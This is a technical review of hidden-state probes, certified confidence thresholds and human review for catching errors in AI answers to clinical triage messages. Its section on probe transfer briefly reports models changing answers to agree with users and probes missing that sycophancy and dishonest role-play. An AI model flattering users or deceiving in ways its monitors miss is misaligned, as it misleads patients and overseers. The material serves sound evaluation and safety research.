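Even a probe trained to detect wrong answers may miss those that draw on something the model has learned about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling such knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. A model that names Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person is probably guessing. But if it says that Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a real association, because Obama lived and worked there.

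The team asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata. To classify each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

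The researchers then trained detectors to separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Agreement among five repeated answers scored 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones, no better than the best probe. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. The detector for associated errors caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%.

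Associated errors were more common for well-known people, making up 29% of LLaMA's errors on the most popular subjects and about 1% on the least popular. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were correct and 14% were associated errors. If the detection rates above held for this group, the detector for associated errors would flag about 84 of them and 167 correct answers per 1,000 questions, so two in three flags would be false alarms.

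Training the model to decline questions ran into the same difficulty. After training on questions that had led to unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of questions that led to associated errors, and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on questions that had led to associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

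Some of the overlap between associated errors and correct answers follows from the definition. The team selected errors that depended on the person's name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer, so the two would be hard to tell apart with a probe on attention. But other interventions, which disturbed the hidden states directly, showed the same similarity. The study covers short factual completions, and nobody has tested whether errors in triage divide in this way. If they do, a probe could miss cases where a model applies a familiar pattern to the wrong patient, and its agreement with the answer would be falsely reassuring.

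### Difficulty, topic and length

A correctness probe can also score well by detecting hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) measured how much this matters on logic puzzles in Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. A probe predicted whether the final answer would be right from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

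On 1,164 new puzzles, adding the hidden states to a baseline of token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included facts about each puzzle, such as the number of steps in its proof, the gain fell to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

Kirin then held difficulty constant by comparing right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had detected more than difficulty. But a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. The probe's success came mostly from pairs in which the model reached the wrong answer sooner, which suggests that both methods detected signs of haste. On school mathematics problems, the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, too close to chance to establish an effect.

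Text features also explained most of the signal in longer mathematical reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared a correctness probe on Qwen3-8B with a classifier that used 11 features of the written solution, such as its length and how often it backtracked. The probe scored 0.81 and the classifier 0.77, a gap smaller than the 0.05 the team had set in advance as the minimum meaningful difference.

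Their analysis of the missed errors matters more for review. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution to see whether it could still reach the right answer. At a 50% cut-off, the probe missed 47% of the wrong solutions in which the model could still have recovered from every point tested. It missed 81% of those in which one step had made recovery very unlikely, and about the same share of wrong solutions to problems that the model had almost no chance of solving from the start. At that cut-off, the probe is therefore more likely to miss the errors that most need a person than those that another attempt might fix. With a lower cut-off, it would catch more of both. The hidden states don't determine this pattern, though, since a probe with different labels and a different design reversed the ranking of recoverable and unrecoverable solutions.

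A reviewer shouldn't expect the probe to locate the faulty step either. On the 4B model, a probe trained to find that step failed in all ten runs to beat a rule that guessed its position from the length of the solution.

The strongest evidence that hidden states can add something beyond the question comes from one model in Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei compared probes with classifiers that used only the question, including its wording, topic and expected difficulty. One of the test sets, ConfabQA, deliberately includes obscure older facts, because otherwise a probe could score well just by noticing that a question concerns events after the model's training. The table puts these results beside those for logic and mathematics:

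| Model and task | Baseline without hidden states | Advantage of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, logic | Token probabilities | 0.153 AUROC |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic | Token probabilities and difficulty | 0.053 AUROC |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Written solution | 0.04 AUROC |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ConfabQA | Question | 2.4 points of accuracy |
| Qwen3-1.7B, obscure facts in ConfabQA | Question | −2.5 points of accuracy |
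| Qwen3-1.7B, PopQA | Question | 4.4 points of accuracy |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | Question | 24.9 points of accuracy |

PopQA is a set of factual questions about people, places and works. When Kazei moved Llama's probe to another question set without retraining it, the probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Model size doesn't explain the gap between the models, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points. Kazei suggests Llama's training may explain it, since Meta taught the Llama 3 models to decline questions they tended to answer confidently and wrongly.

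If message length predicts errors as well as a probe does, a clinic can use length instead and avoid collecting hidden states.

### Why models answer when they could decline

Models often give answers to unanswerable questions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions included some that nobody can answer and others that came with a text lacking the necessary facts.

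The team used a margin similar to the one between YES and NO in the logic study. Just before the model wrote its first token, they took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among those that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know":

Δ = z_answer − z_abstain.

A positive Δ means the model favours answering. Its sign matched what the model then wrote 97.6% of the time. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with a mean AUROC of 0.811. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

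Each part of the network adds its own contribution to Δ. The team attached an adjustable gate to every part and trained the gates so that Δ rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. They trained the gates twice, once with pressure to open and once with pressure to close. The parts whose gates resisted the pressure were the ones that mattered, about 5% of the total in a typical model. Parts that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention. Over the first 80% of the layers, Δ rose even for questions that the model eventually declined, and the late push towards abstention was often too weak to reverse the rise.

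Amplifying the abstention parts up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but it raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. A small classifier trained on the separate contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ, and cut needless abstentions to 13%. Some of this gain probably comes from a better threshold, but the AUROC also rose by 0.082, which changing the threshold could not do.

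When this classifier favours abstention and Δ favours answering, there is good reason to withhold the answer. However, the study covers only unanswerable questions. A model that calls the message about the headache "routine" has made an error on an answerable question, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether their method detects such errors.

Models also differ in how readily they decline. Kazei found that when the models failed to answer questions about recent events correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B only about a third of the time. Pushing Qwen's hidden state towards refusal made 97% of its wrong answers open with typical refusal wording, such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. Pushing the other way turned 23 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, so in most of those cases refusing hadn't kept Qwen from giving a right answer.

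### What a flag needs to establish

Whether a model "knew" the right answer depends on the definition of knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures knowledge by how often a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Scores based on hidden states showed on average 40% more knowledge than scores based on token probabilities. For 9% of questions, the internal score ranked the right answer first even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. As with the triage probe, some of the internal score's ability to rank answers may have come from the training labels.

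Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count a fact as known if the model consistently answers a direct question about it correctly, then look for rewordings that make the model fail. Steering reduced these errors by up to 22%, compared with less than 8% for errors on facts the model didn't know by this test. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar gap without using hidden states. A Claude model had to choose between two candidates and, separately, answer a question about the decisive fact for each. In 61% of its wrong choices, it answered both factual questions correctly.

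These studies make it likely that some errors occur even when the model has the relevant knowledge, but a clinic doesn't have to determine whether that is true of each message. A disagreement justifies a flag if the model's output was wrong in enough similar disagreements on labelled cases from the same clinic. Even a probe that is wrong in half of its disagreements easily meets the 1% threshold for missed hazards.

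When a task probe confidently contradicts the model's answer, it gives the reviewer another answer to consider. If the probe's confidence is low, the result is only a reason to doubt the model's confidence. If there are signs of corrupted input, the reviewer should check the input. Agreement between the probe and the answer is not enough to release a case, because the probe may make the same error as the model or be unable to detect it.

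None of this requires the model to have known the right answer, used it or concealed it. For the message about the headache, the nurse needs to see that the probe estimated a 90% probability of an emergency, and how often such flags have been right.

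## Setting a threshold that holds on new cases

A clinic can count how often its flags were right last month, but its threshold has to work on messages that nobody has labelled yet. A good AUROC doesn't show where to set that threshold. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how many answers to medical image questions a system could release while keeping the error rate among them below 20%. On one benchmark, a probe and the entropy of the model's token probabilities had almost the same AUROC, 0.627 and 0.625, but the system could release only 2.1% of the answers using the probe and 7.1% using token entropy. Better calibration didn't always allow more answers to be released either. On another benchmark, the system could release 7.6% of the answers using the best-calibrated measure and 11.5% using token entropy, even though token entropy isn't a probability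 of being right.

Like AUROC, calibration error averages over all answers, so it is a poor measure of errors among the most confident answers, which are the ones a system releases.

### How a threshold misses its target

Suppose a developer labels some cases, then searches hundreds of thresholds for the most permissive one at which no more than 20% of the released answers are wrong. This search will tend to pick a threshold that did well partly by chance. For example, if the true error rate at some threshold is 22%, a sample of 100 released answers will still contain 20 or fewer errors more than a third of the time.

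When Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this method, more than 20% of the answers it released on new questions were wrong in 409 of 778 cases (53%). They also tried a fixed rule that needs no labels, releasing every answer to which a probe gave at least 80% confidence. With that rule, the error rate among released answers exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 cases and reached 72% in the worst case.

### Learn-then-Test

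Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a procedure that allows for luck in the sample. The developer chooses a tolerance α, such as 20%, and a failure probability δ, such as 5%. If R(λ) is the true error rate among the answers released at threshold λ, the procedure picks a λ for which

P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee holds however poor the underlying score is, although a poor score will release few answers or none. The procedure has four steps:

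1. List the candidate thresholds, say 100 of them, before looking at the labels. For each one, start from the assumption that its true error rate is above α.
2. Test each candidate on labelled cases. If it releases n of them and k are wrong, compute the probability of seeing k or fewer errors when the true rate is exactly α: p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k). A small p is evidence that the true rate is lower. Checking whether an upper confidence bound on the error rate falls below α amounts to the same test.
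3. Correct for the number of tests. With 100 candidates, a few could pass by luck, so the simplest correction (Bonferroni) requires p ≤ δ/100.
4. Of the candidates that pass, use the most permissive. If none passes, there is no certified threshold, and a person has to review everything.

If the tolerated error rate is 20% and a threshold releases 100 answers, it can pass a single test at the 5% level with up to 13 errors. With 100 candidate thresholds, each has to pass at the 0.05% level, which allows at most seven errors.

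The correction is unnecessary if the developer tests thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure. With confidence scores, a natural order is from the strictest threshold to the most permissive. The first threshold has to release a reasonable number of answers, because a very strict one may release so few that it fails for lack of data and ends the search immediately.

At the clinic's tolerance of 1%, with 100 candidates, the sample must include 757 released messages even if none of them contains a hazard. The first test in a fixed order requires 299 if there are no missed hazards and 473 if there is one.

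Learn-then-Test grew out of conformal prediction, which gives a different guarantee. A conformal method returns a set of possible answers and uses labelled cases to decide how large the set must be to include the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. In triage, the set could be "routine", "urgent" or both, and the clinic could send every message that gets both to a nurse. But the 90% applies to all messages together, so if half of them received a single answer, all the errors could fall in that half, making 20% of the released answers wrong. A clinic that cares about the error rate among released answers should certify that rate directly.

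### What the guarantee assumes

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labelled cases are independent draws from the same population as the new ones. Many such guarantees need only exchangeability, a weaker condition. It means that the order of the cases carries no information, so next week's message could just as well have been in the labelled sample.

A new patient group breaks this condition. Suppose a threshold gives an error rate of 10% for adults and 30% for children, and children account for a fifth of the released answers. The overall rate is 14%, which is below 20%. If the clinic takes over a children's practice and children's share rises to three fifths, the overall rate becomes 22%, even though the model and the probe are unchanged.

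A new site may have different patients, scanners and ways of phrasing questions, so it needs its own labelled sample. An updated model also needs a new sample, because its errors and hidden states may change. Earlier work found that probes for harmful requests still ranked prompts about as well on a model's successors as on the original, but the error rate at the old threshold could still differ.

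Repeated cases can also make a threshold look safer than it is. Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked five models every question, and the models often made the same mistakes. When the team treated all the answers as independent, one probe appeared able to release 26.9% of them, but the average error rate per question at that threshold was 20.9%, above the target. The share it could release fell to 6.0% when the team counted each question once, and to zero when they counted each image once, because the benchmark's 2,094 questions concerned only 180 images. A clinic whose patients each write several messages should likewise count patients instead of messages.

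Once the system is running, nurses see only the flagged messages, so a rise in errors among released answers could go unnoticed. The clinic can detect such a rise by also checking a random sample of released answers.

### Nine measures of confidence on medical images

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested five open models that answer questions about images. The models answered between 31% and 72% of questions correctly, depending on the model and benchmark. Among the benchmarks, SLAKE covers X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, PATH-VQA covers pathology slides, and GMAI-MMBench has multiple-choice questions from many medical specialties. A language model graded the answers.

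Two of the nine confidence measures were based on token probabilities, three relied on asking the model again, and four were probes that the team had trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. For each measure, the team used Learn-then-Test with 100 candidate thresholds and a failure probability of 5%.

Without retraining, no measure worked well across all five models together. At a tolerance of 20%, the best measure could release 11.5% of the answers on SLAKE, 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench and none on PATH-VQA.

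A hospital with some labelled cases of its own can use all of them to set the threshold, or spend half on retraining the probe and set the threshold with the rest. The team compared the two with BICR, a probe whose training contrasts hidden states for the real image with those for a blank one. The table shows the share of answers each approach could release at a tolerance of 20%, averaged over five random samples of labels:

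| Benchmark | Labelled questions | Best measure, threshold only | BICR, threshold only | BICR, half the labels for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,000 | 11.3% | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 2,500 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA | 2,500 | 0% | 0% | 11.4% |

These figures require one threshold to work for five models of very different accuracy. A hospital would normally use one model, and the results for single models on SLAKE were much better:

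| Model | Right answers | Best measure, no retraining | BICR, threshold only | BICR, half for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 47.8% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 50.7% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining the probe can be the wrong choice when labels are scarce. With 500 labelled questions, Qwen could release 48.7% of its answers if all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% if half were used for retraining. The original probe ranked Qwen's answers well, and the remaining 250 labels were too few to certify a permissive threshold. With InternVL, retraining was better even at 500 labels, releasing 43.0% of answers compared with 5.7% without it. A developer can try both approaches on the same labels.

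Certified thresholds also held on new questions. In the single-model tests with limited labels, only one of 210 exceeded the 20% tolerance, at 20.3%.

At a tolerance of 10%, a few single models could still release some answers, up to 26.9% for InternVL on SLAKE. At 5%, none of 462 combinations of model, measure and sample size produced a certified threshold. On SLAKE, this was partly because there were too few labels. Even with no errors, the team's bound requires at least 168 released answers to certify a 5% error rate. The fixed rule, which released Qwen's answers with at least 80% confidence, released 161 on the 1,047 test questions. Only 2.5% of those were wrong, but 161 answers were too few to certify 5%. On GMAI-MMBench, the team had 10,878 questions for setting thresholds, so the scores there were probably too weak.

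### A control that never sees the image

Retraining might only teach a probe which kinds of question a model tends to get right. To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on the question's text and category, with no access to the image, the answer or the hidden states. On SLAKE, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.786 and could release 13.3% of the answers, compared with 0.695 and 6.8% for the original BICR probe. So part of what a retrained probe learns is available from the question alone.

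But the retrained probe could release far more than the text classifier. Adding the original probe's score to the text classifier narrowed the gap on SLAKE and left it almost unchanged elsewhere:

| Benchmark | AUROC, text plus original BICR | AUROC, retrained BICR | Released, text plus original BICR | Released, retrained BICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 0.813 | 0.835 | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 0.705 | 0.723 | 0% | 9.3% |
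| PATH-VQA | 0.795 | 0.831 | 1.0% | 11.4% |

On GMAI-MMBench, retraining raised AUROC by 0.018. This was enough to increase the share of answers released from zero to 9.3%, because the ranking improved most among the most confident answers.

### The cost of local labels

Suppose labelling a case takes as long as reviewing it. A threshold that releases 37.6% of answers saves 376 reviews per 1,000 cases, so it takes about 2,700 cases to recover the time spent labelling 1,000. With a threshold that releases 70%, it takes about 1,400. A clinic that already reviews every answer can use those reviews as labels if a single reviewer's verdict is reliable enough. In the triage study, three physicians labelled each case, which would triple the labelling time.

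Triage needs a much stricter tolerance than 20%. If a threshold releases half of all messages, certifying a missed-hazard rate of at most 1% takes about 600 labelled messages when testing one threshold and about 1,500 when testing 100 candidates. Both figures assume that no released message in the sample contains a hazard. The clinic would have to repeat the work after every update that changes the model's answers or hidden states.

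### Moving a probe to a new dataset

Local labels would matter less if a probe trained elsewhere worked everywhere. The evidence looks contradictory, mostly because researchers have tested different kinds of transfer.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, studied RAGTruth, a set of responses that models wrote from supplied material when answering questions, summarising, or describing data records in prose. When LLaMA-2 7B described data records, 86% of its responses contained unsupported claims, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. Flagging every data description and nothing else gave an AUROC of 0.71, close to the leading detector's 0.73 to 0.75. On the data descriptions alone, that detector scored 0.40, worse than chance.

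The team then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. A simple probe's score fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and all five detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The detectors had probably learned to recognise the task instead of the error, since a probe could identify perfectly from the hidden states which task the data came from.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) found much stronger transfer. They trained a detector, a small neural network, on hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. When they trained it on one of four question sets and tested it on another, most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 if the detector's input covered only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 if it also covered the answer.

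All four sets test what the model knows without supplied documents, so a detector that recognises obscure subjects could work on each of them. In RAGTruth, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, and the model goes wrong by departing from them. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their method to catch gaps in knowledge, but not faulty reasoning or errors learned from training data.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the other four. But the probes were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, which made false statements the expected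 ones.

A probe trained on all these kinds of data worked on all of them, so the hidden states do contain a signal common to them. However, these were all kinds the probe had been trained on, and according to the paper, a broadly trained detector may still miss new kinds of deception.

The same study suggests that further training of a model can affect how well probes transfer. In the 70B model, probes trained on factual and similar statements detected answers changed to please the user with an AUROC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after. The team trained new probes for each version, so these results don't show how well an existing probe would work after the model is updated.

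*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, August 2026) reported weak transfer between datasets, even with some labels from the new dataset. The study used ready-made right and wrong responses instead of answers the model had written. The direction that separated right from wrong was nearly the same in two halves of one dataset with different question categories (cosine similarity 0.85), but very different between datasets (0.12). With 500 labels from a new dataset, probes on Mistral-7B averaged an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on that dataset. In a small test on one model, a direction learned from ready-made responses ranked the model's own answers no better than chance.

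| Study | Training data | New data | AUROC on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Responses based on supplied material | Reading-comprehension questions | 0.48–0.55 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | The model's answers from memory | Other questions answered from memory | Mostly 0.75–0.93 |
| Ying and colleagues | True and false statements | Answers changed to please the user | About 0.55 |
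| Lee and colleagues | Ready-made responses | Another dataset, with 500 labels from it | 0.70 |
| Lee and colleagues | Ready-made responses | The model's own answers | 0.48 |

Probes seem to transfer to new cases that involve the same kind of task and error. Even then they can lose accuracy, as Wang's did between two sets of financial questions. A clinic has little reason to expect a probe trained on trivia to work on patient messages.

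A threshold may fail on new data even if the probe ranks answers as well as it did before. Suppose a threshold holds back 80% of wrong answers and releases 90% of right ones. If 10% of all answers are wrong, the error rate among released answers is 2.4%. At a site with harder cases, where 40% are wrong, the error rate is 13%, even if the AUROC is the same at both sites.

### Error rates in different groups of patients

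A certified threshold limits the average error rate, but the rate in one group can be much higher. In the triage study, for example, the error rate among "routine" answers was 27% overall, but 5% for real messages and 60% for cases a physician wrote.

Withholding more answers can make such differences worse. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used five image and text datasets to test classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube or other device, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

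Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets. It lowered accuracy for the worst-off group on photographs labelled by hair colour, and on the X-rays it raised that group's accuracy at some thresholds and lowered it at others. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, every group improved, but unequally. When the classifier answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

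Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At a confidence threshold τ, the classifier answers correctly when the margin is at least τ, wrongly when it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. If F(τ) is the share of cases with a margin below τ, accuracy among the answered cases is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

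Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for the majority and on −0.3 for a minority that makes up a tenth of patients. With a threshold of 1, the results are:

| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Share answered | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Minority | 38% | 34% | 29% |
| Everyone | 80% | 50% | 91% |

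The system meets a 10% error target overall but is wrong about 71% of the minority patients it doesn't refer. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues used a method that minimises the loss in the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Abstaining then improved accuracy in that group on all five datasets, although small gaps remained on the X-rays and on photographs of birds. The method requires a group label for each training case, and a hospital may not record the relevant one, such as whether an X-ray shows a tube.

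A clinic that knows its groups can use Learn-then-Test to certify an error rate for each of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control several risks at once by computing a p-value for each risk and accepting a threshold only if the largest p-value is small enough. Each group needs enough labelled cases of its own. With 100 candidate thresholds and a 1% tolerance, that means at least 757 labelled released messages per group, even if none contains a hazard. If a group sends 5% of the clinic's messages and the system releases half of those, a random sample would need about 30,000 messages to include that many, so the clinic should label extra messages from small groups.

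Until a patient group has its own certified threshold, the safe option is for nurses to review all its messages, but those patients may wait longer for a reply.

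## What human review does with flagged cases

Passing a message to a nurse prevents harm only if she decides better than the model did. The simplest abstention rules assume that she always finds the right answer. In experiments, doctors and other reviewers are often wrong, and knowing that a model has deferred to them can change their decisions.

### A worked example with 10,000 messages

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 contain a hazard. With the sensitivity (45.1%) and specificity (84.4%) that Basu and colleagues measured for Qwen, the model catches 45 of the hazards and answers "routine" to the other 55. It also answers "routine" to 8,356 harmless messages. A probe then checks every "routine" answer. If it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which are assumptions and not measurements, it flags about 49 of the missed hazards and 418 harmless messages.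 The share of flags that are real is

49 / (49 + 418) ≈ 11%.

The nurse therefore opens nine or ten flagged messages for each real hazard among them. Most flags are false because harmless messages are so common. With a specificity of 99%, the probe would flag only 84 harmless messages, and 37% of its flags would be real hazards.

The model's "routine" is right for 89% of the flagged messages, so a nurse can improve the outcome while making more mistakes than the model. Suppose she judges 80% of the hazards and 80% of the harmless messages correctly. She then misses 10 hazards and raises 84 false alarms, which makes 94 errors compared with the model's 49, all of which are missed hazards. With losses of 100 for a missed hazard, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, the total loss would be 4,900 if the flagged answers were released and about 1,600 if they were reviewed. Review would break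 even if she caught only 13% of the hazards.

How many hazards remain depends on both the probe and the nurse:

| Model's misses that the probe flags | Flagged hazards that the nurse catches | Hazards corrected | Hazards still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 of 55 | All | 49 | 6 |
| 49 of 55 | 80% | 39 | 16 |
| 49 of 55 | Half | 25 | 30 |
| 27 of 55 | All | 27 | 28 |
| 27 of 55 | Half | 14 | 41 |

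A probe that catches 90% of all hazards can still catch a smaller share of those the model misses. If the ten hazards the probe overlooks are all among the 55 the model misses, the probe flags 45 of the 55. If the 90% was measured on easier or artificial cases, the probe might flag only half of the model's misses, and just 6% of its flags would be actual hazards. The probe may have done even worse on the real messages in the triage study.

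*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) similarly found that results depended on both the AI's detection and the reviewers' corrections, in a simulation of case reviews for the US food-assistance programme. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors. The number was also 17 when the AI's detection rate was lowered from 80% to 60%. When reviewers also checked some unflagged cases, 24 or 25 jurisdictions reached the target.

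### Learning to defer

A nurse may be reliable on complications of pregnancy but weak on drug interactions, and a clinic could consider this when choosing which messages to send her. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel call this learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Ordinary rejection methods apply a fixed penalty to every case the model declines to decide. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the loss the human decision-maker would incur on the case. The two methods are equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be if the human were always right.

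Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. A similar argument applies if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when every error costs the same. Let m(x) be the probability that the model's most likely answer to case x is right, and e(x) the probability that the expert is right on such a case. The model should defer when

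e(x) ≥ m(x).

The model should defer to the expert when e(x) − c ≥ m(x), where e(x) and m(x) are the probabilities that the expert and the model are right, and c is the penalty for asking the expert, on a scale where an error has a penalty of 1. A model with only 60% confidence should still answer if the expert is right 55% of the time on similar cases.

A classifier can learn the deferral rule from data if "defer" is added to its possible answers. Each training case needs a true label and the expert's own answer. Training always rewards the true label, but rewards "defer" only when the expert was right. The classifier can then specialise in cases that the expert gets wrong. In one illustration, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither, but one that can defer leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the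 smaller one.

Triage needs a version with unequal costs. As before, p is the probability of a hazard, C the loss from missing it and r the cost of a review. Let s be the probability that the nurse recognises a hazard of this kind, f the probability that she raises a false alarm on a harmless message, and F the loss from a false alarm. Review is worthwhile when

p × s × C > r + (1 − p) × f × F.

The left side is the loss she can expect to prevent, and the right side is the loss from her time and false alarms. With the losses above and f at 20%, the threshold for p is 1.7% if she recognises 80% of such hazards and 6.9% if she recognises 20%. In the second case, the clinic should probably find a different reviewer for those messages before it raises the threshold.

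Estimates of s and f usually come from decisions that people made on their own. These estimates will mislead the clinic if people decide differently once a model starts deferring cases to them.

### Shared mistakes

A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on flagged ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal. Individual volunteers had labelled ordinary photographs with 96% accuracy. The team recruited 198 other people online and gave each 80 photographs on which a model had deferred. When given no information about the model, these participants were right 58.4% of the time.

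The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on half. People were right on about 66% of the photographs that the model classified correctly, but on only about 51% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. The photographs that the model got wrong were also harder for people, so human judgment added little on them.

The overlap between human and AI errors may be smaller among specialists. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* describes 223 breast cancers that an AI system would have ruled out. Radiologists had also missed 82 of them but had recalled the other 141 patients for further tests.

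Doctors who can see an AI's answer don't always outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes randomised trials in which the combination had no automatic advantage. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, a model's answers to questions about skin disease. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the model alone was right about 87% of the time on the 192 questions for which the study reports its results in detail. These averages cover all cases, whereas a good flag selects cases on which the model is unusually likely to be wrong, so a reviewer has more room to improve on it.

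### How deferral changes decisions

Bondi and colleagues also varied what people saw. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.9% when people saw only a note that the model had deferred. The published averages imply accuracy of about 59% when people saw both the note and the model's prediction, and between 56% and 57% when they saw the prediction alone. The researchers think the note led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. They don't expect the result to hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

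A study of clinicians found a less reassuring effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on written case descriptions. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. Clinicians first judged three cases alone. They then judged six more with an AI that either showed all its predictions or withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that it was deferring. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of the total withheld. For the diagnoses affected, the results were:

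| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

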